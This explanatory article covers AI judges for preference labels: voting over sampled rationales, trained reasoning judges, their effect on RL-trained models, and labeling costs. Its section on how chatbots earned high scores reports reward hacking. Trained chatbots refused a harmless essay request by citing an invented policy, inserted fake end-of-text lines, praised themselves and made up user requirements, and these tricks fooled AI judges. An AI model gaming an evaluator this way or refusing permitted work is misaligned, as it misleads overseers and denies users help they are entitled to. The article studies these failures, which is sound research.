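Averaging or voting can do harm, as the example of two hypothetical judges illustrates. Judge A is right 90% of the time on 80% of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, so a single sample is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of pairs. Judge B is right 95% of the time on 70% of pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, which gives 78.5%. The table shows how often the majority is right if every rationale for a pair is drawn independently.

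| Votes | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| 9 | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| 15 | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| 25 | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% | 70.0% |

With unlimited votes, each judge is right on every pair it usually gets right and wrong on all the others. Judge A ends up slightly more accurate than with one sample, and Judge B much less accurate. Voting removes random errors on pairs the judge usually gets right, but it makes the verdict always wrong on pairs where most of the rationales make the same mistake.

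Both judges do best with only a few votes. Three to five are enough to correct most errors on the easier pairs. On the harder pairs, the correct verdict wins some small votes by chance but is less likely to win larger ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which is true only if the right answer is the most likely one on every question. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

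Worse rationales are a more likely cause of the drop in the test on summaries than shared error. If shared error had caused it, 16 rationales should have done noticeably worse than four, just as Judge B in the examples loses almost four points between three votes and 15, but they did not.

### Experiments in which sampling helped

Bai and colleagues slightly improved harm judgments by averaging five rationales. The clearest gains since then have come from mathematics. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained small Gemma models to check solutions to grade-school problems. The model reads one solution, checks it step by step and answers "Yes" if it is correct or "No" if it isn't. The solution's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate checks. The paper calls this average "majority voting".

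In one problem, a songwriter spends four hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The problem asks what percentage of her time went into editing. The proposed solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%, but the correct answer is 20%. The judge's average score for this solution was 0.25. If most checks ended close to certainty, as verdicts after a rationale usually do, about a quarter of them approved the wrong answer. A single check would then have had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the error, but the average was well below 0.5.

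When the judge had to pick the best of several solutions, averaging two checks beat one greedy check, and further checks helped at all three model sizes. But sampling did not make up for a lack of training. Gemini 1.0 Pro is a more capable model, but Zhang and colleagues only prompted it to do the checking, and it did worse than the trained Gemma judges with the same number of votes.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison missing from the test on summaries. Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, writes its own principles for each comparison, critiques the responses and scores each response from 1 to 10. The researchers combine samples by adding up each response's scores. They tested the judge with greedy decoding, with one sample at a temperature of 0.5, and with 8 and 32 samples.

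Averaged over several reward-model benchmarks, greedy decoding scored 69.9, a single sample 67.9, eight samples 70.6 and 32 samples 71.0. Using 32 samples therefore gained 3.1 points over one sample but only 1.1 over greedy decoding, which is the alternative a developer would otherwise use. For a pairwise judge built on the same Gemma model, eight samples scored 67.6, above the 67.0 for one sample but still below the 67.8 for greedy decoding.

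Some of DeepSeek-GRM's gain may come from breaking ties. Two responses can easily both get a 7 in one sample, but their totals over eight samples are less likely to be equal. The pairwise judge also did better when its votes used token probabilities, reaching 68.1 with eight samples.

Taking 32 samples raised the judge's score only slightly on the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark, from 64.7 with greedy decoding to 65.3. On RewardBench, where most comparisons have a clearly better response, the score rose from 86.0 to 88.5, about the same as a single run of a version of the judge built on a 671-billion-parameter model.

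In the REIFE tests, Liu and colleagues also tried self-consistency, having each of the 25 open models write nine rationales at a temperature of 0.7 and taking the majority verdict. Average agreement was 66.2%, which only recovered the 0.6 points lost with a single rationale. Strong judges may gain more. The best result from any model on each test set averaged 86.1% with nine rationales, compared with 85.2% with one.

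The same researchers also tried voting across five different prompts, which could in principle reduce errors caused by the wording of any one prompt. The vote reached 67.3%, about half a point above the five prompts' individual average of 66.8% but below the best single prompt, at 67.6%.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found a more consistent benefit when judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. They ran three open judges three times each and took each judge's majority verdict. All three judges did better this way than in a single run or with sampling switched off. Two of them are reasoning models, so their working text could differ from run to run.

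The next table brings these results together. The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Judge and task | Greedy | One sample | Several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, factual consistency | 58.4 | 59.1 | 61.4 (3 samples) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, factual consistency | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.3 (3) |
| Qwen3-32B, factual consistency | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.6 (3) |
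| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, reward benchmarks | 69.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 (32) |
| Pairwise Gemma judge, reward benchmarks | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 (8) |
| 25 open models, REIFE | 65.6 | – | 66.2 (9) |
| PaLM 2 L, Reddit summaries | 78.0 | – | 76.2 (16 per order, temperature 0.3) |

Combining several samples was more accurate than using one in every row that allows the comparison. It also beats greedy decoding if voting recovers more accuracy than the judge loses by sampling. The three judges of factual consistency lost none, so voting was a clear gain. The pairwise Gemma judge lost slightly more than voting over eight samples recovered, and PaLM 2 L may have lost even more.

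### Errors that more votes cannot fix

Shared error also sets a limit on human-preference data. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems between which people had a clear preference. For each pair, it reports the smallest sample size at which the judge's verdicts favored the system people preferred at least 95% of the time. The verdicts cover different responses instead of repeatedly sampling one comparison, but the paper still tests whether more verdicts bring a judge closer to people.

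For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes were noisier and needed at least 50 on eight pairs. But Claude Sonnet failed to reach the human result on six pairs at any sample size tested, Opus on eight, and a judge called Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge either favored the system that humans did not or split its verdicts too evenly. When a judge favors the wrong system, more verdicts only make the wrong result more certain.

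Using different models as judges reduces this problem less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel on all three datasets. Rationales from one judge come from the same model and usually the same prompt, so their errors are probably even more correlated than those of different models.

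A filter can help by adding information that the votes do not contain. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a critique had led to the right choice, and counted only the half of the samples that it rated highest. With 32 samples, this raised the overall score from 71.0 to 72.8, and the score on human preferences from 65.3 to 67.2. Keeping only the single highest-rated sample gave 71.5 overall, which was also better than counting all 32. Training the filter requires comparisons with known winners, and part of its benefit may come from having a second trained judge.

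### How many samples to take

Whether to sample at all matters more than how many samples to draw. To decide, a developer can test three versions on the same human-labeled comparisons: one greedy rationale per order, one sampled rationale per order, and several sampled rationales per order. Comparing the first two shows how much accuracy is lost by sampling, and comparing the last two shows how much is gained by combining verdicts. If several samples do no better than greedy decoding, there is no reason to use them for hard labels.

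If extra samples do help, a few give most of the benefit. DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points from one sample to eight, and only another 0.4 from eight to 32. Three runs were enough for the gains in *Rating Roulette*. Two to four rationales in each order are therefore a sensible starting point. Taking equal numbers in both orders matters more than the exact total, because extra samples in a single order only repeat its position bias.

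A lower temperature may preserve the quality of the rationales, but it makes them more alike. In the test on summaries, even a temperature of 0.3 did worse than greedy decoding. For soft labels, a temperature of 1 reflects the judge's own probabilities, but it gave the lowest agreement in that test.

Soft labels need more samples than hard ones. If 60% of a judge's rationales would favor Summary 1, the share observed in four samples has a typical error of 0.24, and with 16 samples the error is still 0.12. This is a problem when someone needs the probability for one particular comparison. It matters less for training a reward model, because the training loss is an average over thousands of comparisons and the errors in their labels partly cancel out.

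*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many repeated verdicts it takes to get a stable majority. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of good responses 50 times, with the order randomized. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

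These numbers measure how stable the verdicts are, not how often they agree with people. The paper counts verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority as incorrect, but it has no human labels for these pairs, and the majority could be wrong. Eleven votes would reproduce Judge B's verdicts well, although Judge B is right more often with three votes.

Developers can also let the number of rationales vary. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes several methods that stop sampling once the result is clear enough. In the simplest version, a developer plans nine votes, alternates the order of the responses and stops as soon as five verdicts agree, because the remaining votes could not change the winner. If 90% of the judge's rationales favor the same response, this takes five or six samples on average instead of nine.

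### When disagreement is a useful warning

Disagreement among samples can show which labels need checking. Suppose Judge B writes five rationales for each pair, and all five verdicts agree on 57% of pairs. Those labels are right 96% of the time, but on the other 43% of pairs, the majority verdict is right only 58% of the time. A labeling team could reasonably send the split pairs to human raters or give them soft labels close to 0.5.

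Split verdicts don't help identify wrong labels when a judge's mistakes are consistent. A hypothetical Judge C is right 95% of the time on 80% of pairs and only 5% of the time on the rest, perhaps because it favors a certain kind of polished answer. Its labels are right about 80% of the time whether or not the five verdicts agree. The developer needs human labels to tell whether a real judge is more like B or C, and should use them to check some unanimous pairs as well as split ones.

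Disagreement in Yagubyan's experiment was concentrated in certain questions. An average of 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority on 14 of the 29 questions, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. In many of the unstable pairs, the judge gave the two responses nearly the same score when it rated them separately, which suggests that it had no real preference.

Yagubyan recommends screening all comparisons with 5 to 10 runs and then judging the ambiguous ones 20 to 50 times. This makes sense for a benchmark that has to name a winner. For preference labels, the extra runs mainly show which response the judge slightly favors, and people may be just as divided on these comparisons. A label near 0.5 records that uncertainty without further sampling.

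The warning can also flag too many pairs to review. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons, with ties allowed. Human raters would have had to review almost two in five comparisons if every split had been sent to them.

If the verdicts on a pair vary within each presentation order, the judge is uncertain or its rationales cover different points, and averaging is reasonable. If every rationale favors whichever response comes first, the votes also split evenly, but because of position bias. More samples would give the same split, so that pair needs a different judge or a person.

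## Judges trained to reason, and models trained on their labels

Training a judge changes which rationales it tends to write, so it might correct a mistake that most of them share. Sampling more rationales can't correct that mistake, because it leaves the judge unchanged.

To train a judge, a developer needs comparisons with a known winner. The judge writes several outputs for each comparison, all with a rationale and a verdict. An output earns a reward of 1 if its verdict names the known winner and 0 if it doesn't, and a training algorithm then makes the rewarded outputs more likely. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which measures each reward rᵢ against the others for the same comparison:

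$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a judge writes five outputs about the cyclist's average speed, and three of them choose the correct response, 24 km/h. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The three correct outputs get an advantage A of +0.82, which makes every token in them more likely, and the two incorrect outputs get −1.22. If all five outputs choose the same response, the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

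The reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces the three right outputs equally, even if one calculates the travel times and another chooses "24 km/h" because it is shorter. Training should eventually favor calculation because it is right more often, but only if the training pairs include enough cases where the shorter response is wrong. *Judging the Justification* (2026) warns that even a trained judge's rationale may not support its verdict. Some datasets include people's written reasons for their choices, but *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the verdict does not use them.

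### How J1 learns to judge

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters, starting from Meta's Llama models and using 22,000 pairs of responses with no human preference labels. For 17,000 pairs, the prompts were real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The losing response came from a language model that altered the request and answered the altered version, much like the wrong responses in LLMBar. The other 5,000 pairs came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the losing response gave a wrong answer.

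The known winner is therefore the response that answers the actual request or solves the problem. Neither kind of pair shows which of two acceptable responses people prefer, so the judge can learn to check responses but isn't directly taught human taste.

Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch. This allows a consistency reward, which the judge earns only if it picks the right response in both orders. A judge that always chose the first response would earn the ordinary reward half the time but never the consistency reward.

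The pointwise version of J1 writes its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The training pairs have winners but no scores, so the reward is 1 if the winner gets the higher score.

The prompt asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. After training, the pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens per comparison, versus 61 for the summary rationales of Lee and colleagues. In one example, two responses add up the sums of all two-element subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. The judge works out that each number appears in five subsets, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then confirms that one response reaches 105 and finds an addition mistake in the other.

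The 8-billion-parameter judge did about as well when it gave scores instead of a verdict, or when the prompt asked it to plan the evaluation first. Penalizing wrong verdicts slightly lowered its average score.

### Better at checking, little better at taste

The table shows accuracy before and after J1 training. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair only if the judge is right in both orders.

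| Test set | What the label mainly records | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Human votes between chatbot answers | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |
| PPE Correctness | Correct answer | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| JudgeBench | Correct answer | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | Meeting every constraint in the request | 30.2% → 48.3% | 52.2% → 69.3% |
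| RM-Bench | Better content despite differences in style | 54.0% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 82.7% |
| RewardBench | Mostly a verified better response | 69.5% → 85.7% | 85.4% → 93.3% |

Only PPE Preference directly tests human taste, and the larger judge gained just 0.4 points on it, or about 41 of 10,200 comparisons. If training changed 2,000 verdicts, chance alone would typically shift the number correct by 45. The smaller judge's gain of 3.9 points is far too large to be luck, but that judge started close to chance and may have become more competent in general. The RewardBench scores are somewhat inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the final version of each judge.

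A model that gives only a score can predict human preferences better than a judge that reasons first. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a reward model that writes no rationale, matched 68.3% of the human votes in PPE Preference, two points more than the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge. On PPE Correctness, it scored six points lower than J1. DeepSeek-BTRM was trained on 237,000 preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a judge can predict these votes relatively well without writing reasons.

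For the conference version of *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger judge on Qwen3-32B, which already had a reasoning mode. Its average over the five benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 80.8, while Llama-70B's had risen from 64.3 to 75.0. Qwen3 probably gained less because it could already reason at length. The new judge scored 76.8% on PPE Correctness. Its overall PPE score of 71.8% implies about 66.8% on PPE Preference, only half a point above the Llama judge.

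Training on both orders did not remove position bias. A pairwise-only version of the Qwen judge was right on 74.6% of PPE Correctness pairs in one order and 74.2% in the other, but on only 65.2% in both. It was right in only one order on about 18% of pairs, so pairs still need to be judged in both orders even when the judge is trained. The pointwise version was right on 69.3% and tied on 13.0%. If ties and verdicts that change with the order each earn half a point, the pointwise version scores 75.8% and the pairwise version 74.4%, so neither has a large advantage.

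*Think-J* first trains a judge on a small set of selected judgments to get it into the habit of reasoning. One of its two methods then trains a critic model to help construct good and bad examples of reasoning, while the other uses rule-based rewards, as J1 does.

None of the J1 comparisons includes the same model trained on the same pairs to give only a label, so part of J1's improvement could come from practice at judging rather than from reasoning. Researchers at Meta and Yale made a closer comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two responses with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each version matched the labels of a larger AI judge, gpt-oss-120b.

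| Qwen3-8B judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Training added about 10 points to either version, while reasoning added about five both before and after training. The trained reasoning judge had an extra advantage because it learned from the larger judge's reasoning as well as its labels. Since those labels came from an AI, the table doesn't show whether the extra five points would make the judge agree more with people.

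### Whether better labels train better models

Agreement is only an intermediate goal if the labels will train another model. Lee and colleagues tested the final result by training two summarizers that differed only in the labeling prompt. For one, the labeling model received short instructions and gave only a label, while for the other it received detailed instructions and wrote a rationale before the label. For each set of labels, they trained a reward model and used it to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. Human raters compared the two summarizers with each other and with the model from before reinforcement learning.

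| Measure | Short, label-only | Detailed, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match human choices | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Summaries preferred over the earlier model's | 63% | 67% |
| Summaries preferred over the other summarizer's | 41% | 59% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

People preferred the summarizer trained on the rationale-first labels 59% of the time, a statistically significant result. The length adjustment, which estimates how often they would have preferred it if both summaries had been equally long, cuts the lead by about half.

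The experiment doesn't show that the rationales caused the improvement, because the detailed prompt also defined coherence, accuracy and coverage. Detailed instructions without a rationale had already raised label agreement to 77.4%. Lee and colleagues did not train a third summarizer on those labels, which would have separated the effect of the rationales from that of the definitions.

The reward models' accuracies are also in the opposite order from the summarizers' results. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out labels may not reflect how useful a reward model is. One reason may be that the held-out labels compare existing summaries, while reinforcement learning produces new kinds. A reward model can rank the existing summaries well and still train the summarizer poorly.

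Training on a much weaker judge's labels gave a similar result, which makes it even less likely that the 1.9-point gain in label agreement explains the 59%. The researchers also trained a summarizer on labels from PaLM 2 XS, whose choices matched people's only 62.7% of the time with the detailed rationale-first prompt. People preferred this summarizer's output to the earlier model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the summarizer trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. The difference was not significant, and both figures were 59% after adjustment for length.

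Agreement alone can't easily explain why a 15-point drop in agreement made little visible difference while a two-point gain came with a clear preference. The weak and strong judges shared the detailed criteria and the rationale-first format, and the short-prompt judge had neither. Either the criteria or the format could have affected what the summarizer learned in a way that agreement doesn't measure. Chance may also play a part, since summarizers trained with the detailed prompt and PaLM 2 L beat the earlier model 71% of the time in one comparison and 67% in another.

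The comparison with human labels shows a similar mismatch. Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, but they produced final models that were at least as good.

| Task | AI labels | Reward model accuracy: human labels, AI labels | Human ratings of the final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | With rationales | 79.3%, 74.2% | AI-label model preferred 50% of the time |
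| Helpfulness | With rationales | 76.0%, 67.8% | AI-label model preferred 52% of the time |
| Harmlessness | Label-only | 72.1%, 69.7% | Harmless responses: 76% with human labels, 88% with AI labels |

AI labels clearly outperformed human labels only on harmlessness, the task for which the judge wrote no rationales. This shows that AI labels can train a good model without rationales, but it is not evidence against using rationales, because the advantage could be due to the task or the older human labels.

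In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS directly scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a rationale or a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summarizer to the one trained on the same judge's rationale-first labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids the loss from training a reward model and the risk of that model becoming outdated.

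### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

A reasoning judge can also supply the reward directly. Whitehouse and colleagues report that a follow-up method using J1 this way did best on tasks both with and without checkable answers. The Meta and Yale researchers looked more closely at what a model learns from such a judge.

They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, using it to label the training data for smaller judges and later to evaluate the models trained with those judges. Every judge therefore had the same target, but the experiment used no human preferences. The main procedure had four steps.

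1. The gold-standard judge reasoned about responses to a wide range of requests and scored each from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges on these scores. Judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to give only a score, and judges with 1.7 to 8 billion learned to reason first. The reasoning judges imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, then practiced further with GRPO, which mainly reduced badly formatted outputs.
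3. Three small chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, learned by reinforcement to write responses that earned high scores from one of the trained judges.
4. The gold-standard judge scored the chatbots' responses to 1,000 new requests.

All the chatbots trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking, meaning they learned to raise their scores without doing the task better. Most eventually got the top score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalizing a chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

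When chatbots were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their gold-standard scores rose instead of falling, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores still fell eventually, though less severely than without reasoning.

Ordinary agreement did not predict these outcomes. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

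| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from verdict rewards only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

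The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but it was much worse for training. Agreement on a fixed set of responses doesn't show what happens when training pushes a chatbot toward responses that the judge overrates.

The scoring guides tested whether a non-reasoning judge could benefit from the gold-standard judge's thinking. The gold-standard judge wrote specific criteria for each request, and the non-reasoning judge received them during its own training and the chatbot's. The guides raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained Qwen3-14B, but by only two points for the trained one. Even with the guides, the chatbots learned to exploit the judge.

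More reasoning gave better results. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose with effort, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. Chatbots trained with the low-effort judge showed the most reward hacking. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but on average not as well as those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, 125,000 instead of about 165,000, so the length of its reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

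Reasoning alone was not enough. The judges trained only with rewards for accurate scores also reasoned, but the chatbots trained on their labels ended up exploiting them. The recipe for these judges resembles J1's more than the imitation recipe does. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without any of this training produced only limited improvement.

### How the chatbots earned their high scores

The researchers then read the responses of a Llama chatbot trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The chatbot refuses, claiming that platform policy forbids it to write text. It then adds a line that appears to end the response. After that line, it praises the refusal as correct and makes up a policy that bans exactly this request.

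The gold-standard judge treated the invented policy as real. It reasoned that the refusal was appropriate and that nothing in the response was adversarial, and gave it 9 out of 9. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very poor scores to responses crafted to win high ones. The researchers changed the prompt several times, including by adding rules against this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

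These scores are not evidence that the chatbot improved. It refused a harmless request that an ordinary chatbot could easily have answered, and the researchers found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The slower rise in scores earlier in training may have included some real improvement, but the experiment had no human ratings that could show this.

Imitation may explain why the trick worked on both judges. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold-standard judge can also pick up its weaknesses, so a response that fools one is more likely to fool the other. The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the gold-standard judge did not share, so when chatbots exploited them, the gold-standard judge's scores fell. If so, the reasoning judges led the chatbots to exploit the gold-standard judge as well as the judge that trained them.

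The strategy also fooled another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing a chatbot's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The researchers tested the Llama chatbot above and another version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge. The table shows their style-adjusted win rates alongside those of much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
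|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The version trained with the pairwise judge used somewhat different tricks. It inserted false end-of-text messages, praised its own response repeatedly, and made up extra user requirements that its response already met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's real requirements and mark down the competitor for missing them. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 was told to write its own answer before judging and to explain its verdict, but the tricks still worked. A judge can apply criteria carefully in its rationale and still reach a bad verdict if the criteria came from the response it is judging.

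The researchers recommend training judges on adversarial responses, updating their prompts and scoring guides, and combining several judges. Adding a second AI judge is not enough, because both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 rewarded these responses. A person who read a few of the responses would have noticed that the chatbot was refusing to write a simple essay.

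## What rationales cost and how to spend a labeling budget

AI companies charge for the text a judge reads and, at a higher rate, for the text it writes. A label-only judge writes almost nothing, so nearly all of its cost comes from reading the prompt. A rationale adds output to every call, and order swapping and repeated sampling multiply the total cost.

### The cost of one label

Suppose a judge sees each pair in m orders and writes K rationales per order. If the prompt has n_in tokens, each rationale has n_r tokens, and the prices per token are p_in for input and p_out for output, then

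$$\text{cost per label} = m\,K\,\left(n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{r}}\,p_{\text{out}}\right)$$

The formula leaves out the verdict, which is usually only a few tokens. Text from reasoning mode counts toward n_r even if the provider hides it.

Lee and colleagues made this calculation for the Reddit summaries. Their own judge was PaLM 2, but they used the September 2023 prices of GPT-4, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the rationale 61, so judging both orders cost

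$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) = \$0.057$$

For comparison, Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would have cost about $0.67. Both the human and AI estimates are incomplete because Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge.

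The rationale accounts for only $0.007 of the estimated $0.057, but that estimate covers only the first of the procedure's two calls. In the second, the judge rereads the prompt along with its rationale, 891 tokens in all, so the researchers can obtain the label. Counting that call at full price nearly doubles the cost.

| Procedure, at 2023 GPT-4 prices | Cost per label |
|---|---|
| Label-only, both orders | $0.050 |
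| One rationale per order, first call only | $0.057 |
| One rationale per order, both calls | $0.11 |
| 16 rationales per order, first calls only | $0.91 |
| 16 rationales per order, both calls | $1.77 |
| One human label | $0.67 |

The figures for 16 rationales assume that the provider charges for the prompt again for every rationale. On that basis, 12 rationales per order already cost more than a human label. If the provider charged for each prompt once and generated all 16 rationales from it, the first calls would cost $0.17.

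Dividing a rationale's extra cost by the extra agreement it produces helps show whether it is worth the price. With detailed instructions, the rationale added 0.6 points of agreement on summaries, or six more matching labels per 1,000. It added $7.32 per 1,000 labels, so each additional match cost about $1.20. Including the second call raises that to about $10. Both estimates depend on the 0.6-point gain, which could be due to chance.

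Most of the $10 pays for reading the same prompt twice. A developer can avoid this by having the judge write its verdict at the end of the rationale, in the same call. The developer can still get the verdict token's probabilities if the API returns them.

### Costs at late-2026 prices

Judging has become much cheaper since 2023, but output now costs more relative to input. GPT-4's output tokens cost twice as much as its input tokens, while for all the newer models below they cost five times as much. The table shows the cost of 1,000 labels with the same 830-token prompt, one call per order and no discounts. It uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and those that OpenAI published for its GPT-6 models in September 2026. It does not cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has since released.

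| Judge (input and output price per million tokens) | Label-only | 61-token rationale | 200 tokens | 982 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna ($0.10, $0.50) | $0.17 | $0.23 | $0.37 | $1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol ($2, $10) | $3.32 | $4.54 | $7.32 | $22.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 ($4, $20) | $6.64 | $9.08 | $14.64 | $45.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ($8, $40) | $13.28 | $18.16 | $29.28 | $91.84 |
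| GPT-6 Astra ($10, $50) | $16.60 | $22.70 | $36.60 | $114.80 |
| Share of cost from output | 0% | 27% | 55% | 86% |

The lengths of 200 and 982 tokens are averages for the Qwen3-8B judges that researchers at Meta and Yale trained to reason at medium and high effort. Those judges scored one response at a time, and other models may write much more or less. The input length is also approximate because models divide text into tokens differently. A developer can get both lengths from the usage records of a few dozen trial calls.

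The most expensive combination in the table costs about a sixth of the $670 that Lee and colleagues' estimate implies for 1,000 human labels. Costs also differ greatly between judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 with 982 tokens of reasoning per call costs about a third as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 with no rationale.

Output costs more than input once the rationale is longer than

$$n_{\text{r}} > n_{\text{in}} \times \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}}$$

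For the 830-token prompt, that point is 166 tokens, compared with 415 at 2023 prices. A short explanation uses fewer tokens than that, but most reasoning judges use far more. The threshold rises with the length of the input. If a judge reads 20,000 tokens of documents, 982 tokens of reasoning add only about a quarter to the cost, so shortening the reasoning matters much less.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode made their Qwen3 judges generate more tokens than a short explanation did, about 19 times as many for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 6 times as many for the two larger ones. The total cost rises less, because the judge reads the same prompt either way. For example, if reasoning takes 982 tokens and a short explanation takes 157, the output is 6.3 times as long, but the cost at current price ratios is 3.6 times as high.

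At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, a 61-token rationale adds $1.22 per 1,000 labels. If the rationales still produced six additional matches per 1,000 labels, each match would cost about 20 cents. But that gain was measured on PaLM 2 L and may be larger, smaller or absent with a newer judge.

### Batch and caching discounts

Labeling is rarely urgent, so most developers can use batch processing, in which the provider returns results later at a lower price. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output, and OpenAI lists the same discount for *GPT-6 Astra*. This halves every figure in the table, including the cost of long reasoning.

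Prompt caching lowers only the cost of input. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 5% of the normal input price. Reading costs 10% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

Instructions are the easiest part of a prompt to cache because they are the same for every pair. In Lee and colleagues' detailed prompt, they make up about half of the 830 tokens. Caching 400 of those tokens on Sonnet would save about $1.52 per 1,000 labels once the text is stored. That would cut the cost of judging by 46% with labels only, but by only 7% with 982 tokens of reasoning.

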